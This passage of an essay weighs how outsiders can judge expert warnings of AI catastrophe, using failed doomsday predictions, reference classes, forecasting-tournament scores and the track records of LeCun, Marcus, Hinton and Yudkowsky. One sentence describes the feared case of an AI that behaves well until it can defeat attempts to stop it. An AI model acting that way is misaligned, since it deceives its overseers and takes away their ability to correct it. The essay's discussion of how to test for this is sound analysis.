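Predictions of worldwide disaster have a much worse record than warnings about drugs and chemicals. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. A year earlier, William and Paul Paddock had written in *Famine 1975!* that India was beyond saving. Famines killed far fewer people in the 1970s than Ehrlich predicted, though still many, and India's wheat harvest roughly doubled within a few years as farmers adopted new varieties. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become scarcer and more expensive over the next ten years. Their prices fell and Ehrlich lost, although he would have won the same bet in many other decades.

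Religious predictions of the end of the world go back thousands of years. The American preacher William Miller convinced tens of thousands of followers that Christ would return by October 1844. Scientists have made similar claims. Skeptical Science reports that Guy McPherson, a retired ecology professor, decided in 2002 that climate change would probably drive humans to extinction by 2030. By 2018 the world's population had grown from 6.3 billion to 7.6 billion.

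Ehrlich and the Paddocks extended a trend and underestimated how people would respond to it, and McPherson assumes that natural feedbacks, such as large releases of methane, will suddenly speed up warming. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can go wrong in the same ways. But critics compiled most of this list by looking for predictions that had failed, so it is as selective as any other. Many scientists and politicians also shared Ehrlich's fears, so he was not a lone dissenter.

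### When experts dismiss a danger

Nobody seems to have made even a partial count of dismissals, but some have proved right and others wrong. In the swine flu case, the people who doubted the danger were right. After a soldier died of a virus resembling the 1918 flu, which killed tens of millions of people, the experts President Ford consulted voted unanimously for mass vaccination. Hansen and Tickner recount that one member of the government's advisory committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, saw only minor symptoms in four of them, and concluded that an epidemic was very unlikely. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disease. Not everyone who was right had good reasons, since one consumer group that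 called everyone too alarmist also hinted at a plot to waste taxpayers' money.

Hook's *Scientific Dissent* describes dissenters who were badly wrong to dismiss a danger. The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg denied that HIV causes AIDS. South Africa's government followed his advice and held back prevention and treatment, which led to more than 300,000 avoidable deaths. The statistician R. A. Fisher, a heavy smoker, suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Majorities have dismissed real dangers too. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and most governments took well over half a century to restrict it.

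Another approach is to ask how often scientific majorities are wrong, since a dissenter can be right only when the majority isn't. Hook says dismissed claims rarely turn out to be correct but gives no figure. Slate Star Codex's *How Common Are Science Failures?* gives a rough one. The blog's author could think of three cases since 1900 in which a whole field had stubbornly resisted the truth: Soviet genetics under Trofim Lysenko, Freudian psychoanalysis, and behaviourist psychology. He guessed that about 50 fields had each had about five theories of similar importance, which makes 3 failures in 250, or 1.2%. He then tripled this to allow for undiscovered failures. Even the tripled figure would overstate a typical dissenter's chance of being right, because a false theory can have many rivals that are also false.

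The philosopher Peter Vickers says in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* that no scientific claim has ever been overturned if it met two conditions. At least 95% of the relevant scientists must be willing to state it without hedging, and their community must be large, international and diverse. He worked out these conditions by looking back at known cases, so the perfect record is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

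Ordinary professional opinion is much less reliable than that. *Studies of studies show that we get things wrong* (Goldacre, 2011) cites a review of 51 reports on accepted medical practices, 16 of which (31%) found that the practice didn't work. Researchers probably prefer to test practices they already doubt, so the share of all accepted practices that don't work may be lower.

Expert opinion on AI risk falls far short of Vickers's standard. AI researchers disagree widely about the danger, and hardly any of them would call either safety or catastrophe an established fact. An outsider can't dismiss Yampolskiy or LeCun by arguing that scientific consensus is almost never wrong, because there is no consensus on this question.

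### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

Some people hope to identify individual warnings that are true instead of relying on averages. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy tried to explain how in their book *Warnings* (2017). They call an expert whose accurate warning goes unheeded a Cassandra, after the Trojan princess who foresaw her city's fall but couldn't persuade anyone. According to Shelf Awareness, they studied seven such cases and then turned to current risks, including AI.

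Clarke told Big Think that their criteria cover the person giving the warning, the decision-maker receiving it, the issue itself, and the critics. The person giving the warning should have proven expertise and rely on data. In a talk that MIT News covered, Clarke also said that Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong. Most of the other criteria explain why people ignore a warning. One is "first occurrence syndrome", the tendency to dismiss a predicted disaster because nothing like it has happened before.

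The flaw in Clarke and Eddy's system is that every warning they learned from had come true, because, as Big Think explains, they built it by searching history for past Cassandras. Their cases can show that true warners tend to be data-driven experts whom others ignore, but not whether false warners are any different. McPherson is also a credentialed scientist who cites data and whom most colleagues ignore. The book's Cassandra for the 2008 financial crisis, the analyst Meredith Whitney, correctly warned in 2007 that the bank Citigroup was in trouble. She had the same expertise and manner in 2010, when she predicted that American local governments would default on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt. Nothing on that scale happened.

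The criteria also favour people who warn of a danger over people who doubt one. They treat critics mainly as an obstacle, so they can't identify someone like the committee member who wanted to wait before vaccinating the country. He was an expert with a sound argument whom officials ignored, and he would have made a good Cassandra if he had been giving a warning.

Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) credits Clarke and Eddy with above-average skill at choosing which warnings to investigate, but isn't convinced that they explained how they did it. Their chapters on current risks are a fairer test, because they had to choose those warnings without knowing the outcomes. In *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke calls the experts who gave these warnings "very likely to be right". One chapter warned of a pandemic, and Covid-19 arrived within three years, but most epidemiologists already expected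 a pandemic sooner or later.

Their Cassandra for AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky. His warning sounds outlandish and describes something that has never happened. By their criteria, these features would help explain why people might wrongly ignore it, but false prophecies of doom share them. The most promising criterion is whether the person giving the warning asks to be proved wrong, but this is of little use when nobody can yet run the test. Yudkowsky and LeCun can both say that no one has disproved their claims.

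### Which past cases resemble AI?

Even if outsiders had perfect counts of how often past dissenters were right, they would still have to decide which count to use. Every claim belongs to many reference classes, which are sets of past cases it can be compared to. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem.

A warning that AI will cause a catastrophe is a warning about a hazardous technology. At least in its extreme form, it is also a prediction of the end of the world, a comparison critics have long made. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) note that many of these critics accuse Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that human and machine intelligence will merge in the 2040s, of making a religious argument. The warning also comes from the technology's own makers. Fisher and Severini quote António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who said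 in 2023 that the alarm bells over AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it."

For technological hazards, Mazur's count gives a starting point of 18 in 31, or 58%. Every prediction of the end of the world has failed, but an unbroken run of failures doesn't make the chance exactly zero. A common rule, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

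chance of success next time = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

With no successes in 100 predictions, the chance is 1 in 102, or about 1%. With only 10 predictions it would be 8%, and with 1,000 it would be 0.1%.

No one has counted warnings by a technology's makers, but the record is mixed in the four cases here. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would breed resistant bacteria, and it did. The same year, scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb correctly warned of a nuclear arms race. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, which calculations soon ruled out. In 1974 biologists called for a pause in some of their own experiments on combining genes from different organisms, and the disasters they feared didn't follow. Two of the four warnings proved right, but one more case would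 change that rate noticeably.

| Reference class | Record | Chance that the warning is true | Chance that a dismissal is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards of technology | 18 true of 31 | 58% | 42% |
| Predictions of the end of the world | 0 true of 100 (invented total) | 1% | 99% |
| Warnings by a technology's makers | 2 true of 4 (hand-picked) | 50% | 50% |

The odds implied by 58% are about 140 times those implied by 1%, so people who want to raise alarm or offer reassurance can largely support their conclusion just by choosing which row to use.

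The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest reference class for which there are reliable statistics, but the narrow classes here, such as inventors' warnings that their technology will kill everyone, contain almost no cases. An outsider can at least check that the class matches the content of the claim. Mazur counted a warning as true if there was a real threat to health, so his 58% bears on the claim that AI will seriously harm some people, not on the claim that it will kill everyone. Gelman made a similar objection to Green's count, which compared climate change with dangers that could never have harmed more than a small part of the population.

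Past predictions of the end of the world match the extinction claim better in content but worse in method. Miller calculated his date from the Bible, while Hinton argues from how computers learn and pursue goals. An outsider who thinks this difference matters should start above 1%, but there is no record from which to estimate how far above.

Near-certainty is hard to justify from any of these starting points. An outsider who starts at 58% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 70 to reach Yampolskiy's 99%, and one who starts at 1% needs a ratio of about 10,000. If LeCun's "effectively zero" means 0.1%, an outsider who starts at 1% needs evidence of safety that lowers the odds about tenfold. LeCun's view is therefore much easier to reach from the record of failed doomsdays, so it matters how strong that record is as evidence.

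### Warnings that people heeded

A true warning can look false afterwards because people acted on it. Nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body, and in the late 1970s US regulators faced a debate over whether to ban them. They instead cut the permitted amount and required an additive that blocks the reaction. Manufacturers complied, and within about a year of the start of testing, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of these chemicals. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* still included the nitrite warning. Hansen and Tickner used that list as one of the sources for their 88 cases.

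Acting on a warning sometimes removes any chance of checking it. The antidepressant phenoxypropazine, one of the drugs in Venning's sample, left the market after reports that it damaged the liver, so no one could find out how often it did.

Suppose an outsider thinks a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and that a real danger would cause a disaster 90% of the time if people did nothing. If people do nothing and no disaster follows, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and the chance that the danger was real falls to 9%. If people instead take precautions that cut the chance of disaster to 10%, the ratio is 0.9 and the chance that the danger was real falls only to 47%, so the absence of a disaster is almost no evidence that the warning was false.

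Anyone whose warning doesn't come true can claim that people prevented the harm by heeding it, so an outsider needs independent evidence that the danger was real. Such evidence exists for the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 chemists warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy it. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, two years before governments agreed to phase the gases out, and the layer has begun to recover as the gases have declined.

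The warning about the year 2000 software fault is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on the day. Engineers had found and fixed real faults, so the warning wasn't baseless. But little went wrong in Italy or Russia either, where people had done much less to prepare. This suggests that the most dramatic predictions were wrong, although those countries also depended less on computers and benefited from software repaired elsewhere.

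The same difficulty will arise with AI. Marcus Williams's estimate of a 70% chance of extinction within three years assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. If governments regulate and everyone survives, that outcome will neither confirm nor refute his estimate. LeCun could then say he had been right, but he would partly owe that to precautions taken by people who disagreed with him. An outsider could learn more by comparing companies or countries that took different precautions, as long as a failure in one of them didn't harm everyone.

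### What survivors can count

The record of failed doomsday predictions is also biased, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it. Survivors will always find that every such prediction has failed, however dangerous the world has been.

Suppose that 100 independent threats each had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving them all, but any survivors would see a perfect record of false alarms. They would see the same record if every threat had been imaginary. On this view, the record has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it can't help an outsider tell the two cases apart.

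Some philosophers think this goes too far. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed anything else, but should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is some evidence that past threats were small. If each of the 100 had carried a 10% risk, the chance of surviving them all would have been about 1 in 38,000, so it is hard to believe they were that dangerous. Survival is much weaker evidence against risks of 1% or less, and a 1% chance of extinction would still be very serious.

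The defect affects only predictions of events that would leave no witnesses. Ehrlich predicted hundreds of millions of deaths in a world of more than three billion people, so many people would have survived to confirm it. Failed predictions of famines and shortages therefore count fully in the track record.

Lesser disasters can also help researchers estimate the chance of greater ones, and Gelman has long argued for extrapolating from such precursors. In 1975 an official study of US nuclear power estimated the chance of an accident like the later one at Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor ran. Hansen and Tickner note that the study left out human error, among other things. The accident happened in 1979, when US power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years in total. One accident couldn't establish the true probability, but it made the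 low end of the range much less plausible.

AI may provide similar evidence. The median expert on the LEAP panel thought that AI would probably cause a disaster by 2050 that falls far short of a global catastrophe, and people could check that forecast. If such disasters became common, a larger one would look more likely. If disasters remained rare even as AI became far more capable, Hinton's and Yudkowsky's warnings would both lose some support, unless precautions had prevented the disasters.

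Some alarmed experts fear a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to defeat any attempt to stop it. If they are right, there could be few accidents beforehand, just as there would be if AI were safe, so an outsider can't test this warning by counting disasters. Experiments that look for hidden goals or deception in AI systems would be more informative.

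## Track records of prediction

Outsiders who can't follow an expert's reasoning can still check whether her earlier predictions came true. In Goldman's example, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check whether a predicted eclipse happens. He thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. One right answer to a yes-or-no question could be luck, but a doctor who keeps choosing well among thousands of drugs must know something that other people don't. A novice who has established that an expert has such knowledge can also place some trust in the people the expert trained and the colleagues she recommends.

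Huang's *Track Records* describes two difficulties in checking experts' track records. Outsiders know little about what experts used to believe, because only a fraction of it is published and few people look it up. They also usually lack the knowledge to tell whether those beliefs were true. Forecasting tournaments largely avoid both problems, since the organisers record every answer in advance and ask about events that anyone can check later.

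Huang shows with a computer simulation that even a complete, public record can mislead. Simulated scientists repeatedly toss a biased coin to estimate how often it lands heads, and everyone can see how well each has predicted past tosses. The scientists do better when they rely only on their own tosses than when they also borrow opinions from whoever has the best record so far. Borrowing makes the group settle too early on the views of a few people, and being consulted often then becomes a weaker sign of accuracy. An outsider who trusts the AI forecaster quoted most often could be relying on an early lead that came partly from luck.

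### How to score a forecast

Someone who gives an event a 10% chance isn't simply wrong if it happens, so a fair score has to take the probability into account. The Brier score does this by squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

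In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Three years earlier, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts had given it 8.6%. On the Brier scale, where 0 is the best score and 1 the worst, the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts scored (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84. If AI had fallen short, the scores would have been about 0.0005 and 0.007, and both groups would have looked excellent.

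Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance. If she says so, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she says 0% to sound decisive, it worsens to 0.20, and if she says 60% to attract attention, it worsens to 0.32.

The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, a likelihood ratio of 3.7 in the experts' favour. An outsider who had trusted the two groups equally should now lean towards the experts on questions like this one, but one result can't show which group is better overall.

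### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Those forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They forecast and debated in four stages, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

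The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading one another.

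The experts were not a random sample of their professions. Readers of the announcement pointed out that about 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The gap between 3% and 0.38% may therefore partly reflect who joined and who stayed.

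By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 concerned AI benchmarks, standard tests of what AI systems can do. MATH has competition problems, MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

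| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this greatly exaggerates the evidence because all four results depended on how fast language models improved. Someone who was wrong about that would have been wrong on every question.

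The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts knew more about AI, or they expected more of new technology in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate.

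Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two very simple methods: assuming that nothing would change, and assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though there was no evidence that it beat the second method.

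The institute had hoped to use accuracy on the short-run questions to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. But people with accurate short-run forecasts were neither more nor less worried about extinction than people with inaccurate ones. An outsider therefore can't use the tournament to argue that good forecasters are either afraid of AI or unafraid of it.

The lack of a link between short-run accuracy and concern about AI is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test was unlikely to find one. According to a passage one reader quoted, the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 short-run indicators. Two groups that make nearly the same forecasts will get nearly the same scores, even if one is badly wrong about 2100. For example, if an event happens that worried forecasters gave a 30% chance and unworried ones gave 25%, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2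 in favor of the worried group.

One result did favour the less worried. The participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The institute is testing whether this skill is an early sign of accuracy, but someone could have it simply by knowing what forecasters tend to think.

### Forecasts of AI progress from 2021 to 2026

Other forecasters also underestimated AI in the early 2020s. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Their predictions were much too low, as were those in his contest for 2023, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). In mid-2022 researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expected it to take years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT came out a few months later.

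Forecasts for 2025 were much better. The website AI Digest collected predictions of that year's AI progress from 421 people, and the research group Epoch AI helped analyse the results. Three quarters of the forecasters thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and half of all the forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030.

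| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
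| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it seems, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time people were answering. The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects on the world than about test scores. They predicted only about half the revenue that the companies earned and overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so this survey can't show which group is right about the long run.

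AI also progressed quickly towards the level that forecasters had predicted for the end of 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system can complete 80% of the time. In April and May the LEAP panel's median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that one of Anthropic's models reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

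The biggest surprise came in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving any of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that in 2025 the panel's median expert and median superforecaster both gave AI about a 20% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians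 confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid.

Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the institute's article, had said 40%, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or hype. Hassabis turned out to be nearly right about the date, although a rival company solved one. An executive's boast about capability can be accurate even though he profits from people believing it.

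Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) have also moved earlier in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Repeated changes in one direction suggest that the old forecasts were too late. If forecasters can predict the direction of their next revision, they should make it now. But *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, pushed their dates back during 2025 and then brought them forward in 2026. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the field has few forecasts with known outcomes, so nobody can yet say how reliable its methods are.

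### Four experts' predictions

Famous experts rarely enter forecasting tournaments, so outsiders have to piece together their records from interviews, talks and posts. They should apply the same rule to every expert, counting only dated statements that ordinary people can check and judging them by what the expert said at the time. The table applies this rule to three statements each by LeCun, Marcus, Hinton and Yudkowsky. All four have made many other predictions, so the results don't show how often each of them is right.

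| Expert | Statement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 2016: intelligent machines will have to learn mostly from data that nobody has labelled | Right so far: language models learn mainly from unlabelled text |
| LeCun | 2022: a system trained only on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong: chatbots could answer such questions by 2023 |
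| LeCun | 2025: within five years nobody sensible will build AI systems around language models | Undecided until 2030, but the leading systems still use them |
| Marcus | 2022: GPT-4 will still make things up and won't be AGI | Right |
| Marcus | August 2024: the financial bubble in generative AI will probably collapse by the end of the year | Wrong |
| Marcus | 2022: AI will fail at least three of five tests in 2029, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen | Undecided |
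| Hinton | 2015: computers will have something like common sense within a decade | Largely right, though "common sense" is vague |
| Hinton | 2016: deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Wrong at five years, and hospitals still need radiologists at ten |
| Hinton | 2023: AI will surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years | Undecided until 2043 |
| Yudkowsky | 1999: nanotechnology able to destroy the planet will probably arrive by 2010 | Wrong |
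| Yudkowsky | 2001: his own small team's AI will surpass humans between 2005 and 2020 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky | 2022: AI has more than a 16% chance of Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | It happened, and most forecasters had given it a lower chance |

LeCun's statement about the table was bold because he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn such a thing. He was arguing that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, which could still be true of skills such as handling objects. But language models passed the simple test he had offered. By October 2026 he was making an exception for mathematics and software in his claim that AI mostly reproduces what people already know.

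Marcus has done best when predicting that a new model would have familiar faults. GPT-4 did make things up, and so have its successors. This was a fairly safe prediction, so it deserves less credit than a surprising one would. His forecast of a financial collapse was riskier and badly wrong, since the three companies' combined revenue rate reached $30.4 billion by the end of 2025. One of his five tests for 2029 was to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. After the Riemann proof, AI looks likely to pass that test, though the cooking test may well take longer.

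Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. In 2025 he conceded that he had spoken too broadly, saying he had meant only reading images and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to patients, perform procedures and advise other doctors, and regulators must approve image-reading software and hospitals must adopt it. Hinton knew what neural networks could learn but misjudged how quickly that would change a profession. His warning about AI also depends on how people and institutions will respond, and the radiology forecast is a small sign that he judges this less well than he judges the technology.

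Yudkowsky's clearest success is on the Olympiad question. In early 2022, he gave AI a more than 16% chance of gold by the end of 2025, while Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, gave it 8%. Even at exactly 16%, Yudkowsky's Brier score would be 0.71, better than either group's in the tournament. But a person who always expects fast progress will do well whenever progress is fast, and his earlier forecasts predicted far faster progress than occurred.

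### Garfinkel's critique of Yudkowsky

In a much-discussed critique, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk more than to anyone else who is clever and has thought about it for a long time. He focused on Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts, which he thought showed a habit of making dramatic predictions with too much confidence.

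The nanotechnology forecast is the most telling of Garfinkel's examples because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's present view. Yudkowsky thought that a new technology would soon kill everyone by default, and he helped found an institute largely to prevent it. He was only about 20 at the time, and some readers compared the forecast to a silly school essay. Garfinkel replied that few people spend years of their careers on the conclusion of a school essay.

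Garfinkel also discussed Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to write an AI that could improve its own code and quickly transform the world. He thought this might need little computing power. Hanson put more weight on computing power and on what a system had learned. AI has since developed through enormous amounts of both, which fits Hanson's view better. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand that now looks like a dead end.

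Garfinkel said that he had picked examples unfavorable to Yudkowsky and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He later admitted that he had used the first cases that came to mind and hadn't properly defended his conclusion about how much to defer. He still thought the examples showed a bias towards confident, dramatic predictions.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo strongly objected. He wrote that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that cautious people have cleaner records because they never made big claims, and that Yudkowsky saw the importance of AI risk long before most of his critics. Ngo advised correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then taking his general outlook very seriously. Garfinkel replied that being original and giving reliable probabilities are different skills. He argued that a pioneer may be attached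 to his theory, and that some people are early because they are more confident than the evidence allows.

Ngo is right about which ideas deserve study, but an outsider wants a probability, and Ngo and Garfinkel disagree less about Yudkowsky's probabilities than they seem to. Ngo admires Yudkowsky more than Garfinkel does, but he still thinks Yudkowsky is systematically overconfident. Since an admirer and a critic both say Yudkowsky's probabilities are too extreme, an outsider has good reason not to take his near-certainty at face value.

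### From capability to catastrophe

LeCun's critics often treat his failed predictions about language models as proof that he is wrong about the danger of AI. This inference is partly sound. He says current AI isn't clever enough to control people, so his reassurance depends partly on his judgment of what AI can do. If he has underestimated AI before, that part of his reassurance deserves less trust.

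The rest of the inference doesn't follow. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will become able to overpower humanity this century, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.1%. If an outsider decides that the expert always underestimates AI and raises the 10% to 80%, the overall risk is still only 0.8%. To reach 50%, the outsider would also have to raise the 1% to more than 60%, and wrong forecasts about benchmarks give little reason to do that.

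Forecasters in the tournament reasoned similarly. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, from 0.38% to more than 1.5%, when they assumed that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070. They thought that powerful AI would be considerably more dangerous, but far from certain to kill everyone.

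The two probabilities are partly linked. If AI improves faster than experts expect, governments and companies have less time to prepare, and a much more capable system may be harder to control. So an outsider who raises the first probability should probably raise the second a little too. But LeCun has other reasons for confidence, including his trust in safety standards, and the progress of language models doesn't show whether that trust is justified.

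Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. This doesn't show that AI is safe, but his failed predictions do weaken the arguments that depended on them. His early case for catastrophe relied heavily on a single project suddenly pulling far ahead of the rest before anyone could react. That becomes less likely if AI keeps advancing through large, visible and expensive projects. But catastrophe could also come without a sudden jump, for example if companies gradually hand control to systems they don't understand.

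Correct forecasts of AI capability don't earn Hinton and Yudkowsky credit for their forecasts of catastrophe. Yudkowsky had thought it fairly likely that AI would win Olympiad gold, and it did. But an optimist who expected rapid progress and good outcomes would have predicted the gold medal just as well.

### Claims that are hard to score

When Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, he didn't say which measure would stop improving or when. His critics point to the enormous progress since then, and he can reply that models still make things up. Both are true, so his claim can't be clearly scored as right or wrong. Hinton's 2023 statement that in five years AI "may well" reason better than people is hard to score for a different reason, because "may well" allows for it not happening. An outsider can ask such experts for a number, a date and an observable result, and should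 give less credit for predictions without them.

Precisely worded questions can mislead too. The panel's question about Millennium problems counts a solution only when the Clay Institute accepts it. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the Riemann proof can't count before late 2028. Anyone who gave a very low chance of an official solution by 2027 will score well, even if they thought AI was useless at mathematics. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median answer of December 2035, but it requires an AI to work independently, so the proof Alpöge produced with Claude doesn't count. A reader who sees only the scores could conclude that AI was progressing more slowly than it was.

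Critics and admirers can both mislead by choosing examples. Suppose an expert makes 100 predictions, each with 80% confidence, and 80 come true. Her confidence matched her accuracy, but a critic could cite only the 20 misses and an admirer only the 80 hits. Tournaments prevent this by asking many people the same questions, which is their main advantage. Without a tournament, an outsider can at least check everything an expert predicted in a single book or year. Experts also choose which opinions to publish, and Huang notes that they may prefer to share controversial ones, which would make their public record worse than their judgment.

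Some predictions can't be proven wrong until it is too late to learn from them. Every year without a catastrophe is compatible with both Yampolskiy's undated 99% and LeCun's "effectively zero". Even when there is a deadline, scoring barely distinguishes between low probabilities. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, someone who said 2% will have a Brier score of 0.0004, and someone who said 0.1% will have 0.000001. Both scores are almost perfect, although the odds differ by a factor of about 20.

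Outsiders can learn more from earlier events on which experts disagree. The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of AI, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. On the speed of AI progress, a yes would therefore favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

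## Incentives and interests

No expert has a record of predicting catastrophes from superhuman AI, so people often judge the experts by their motives instead. They dismiss Amodei because he sells AI, or LeCun because he is building a competing kind of AI. Goldman lists interests and biases among his five sources of evidence for judging experts. His likelihood ratio can test for them by comparing how likely a person would be to make a claim if it were false with how likely they would be to make it if it were true.

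### What a motive does to a claim

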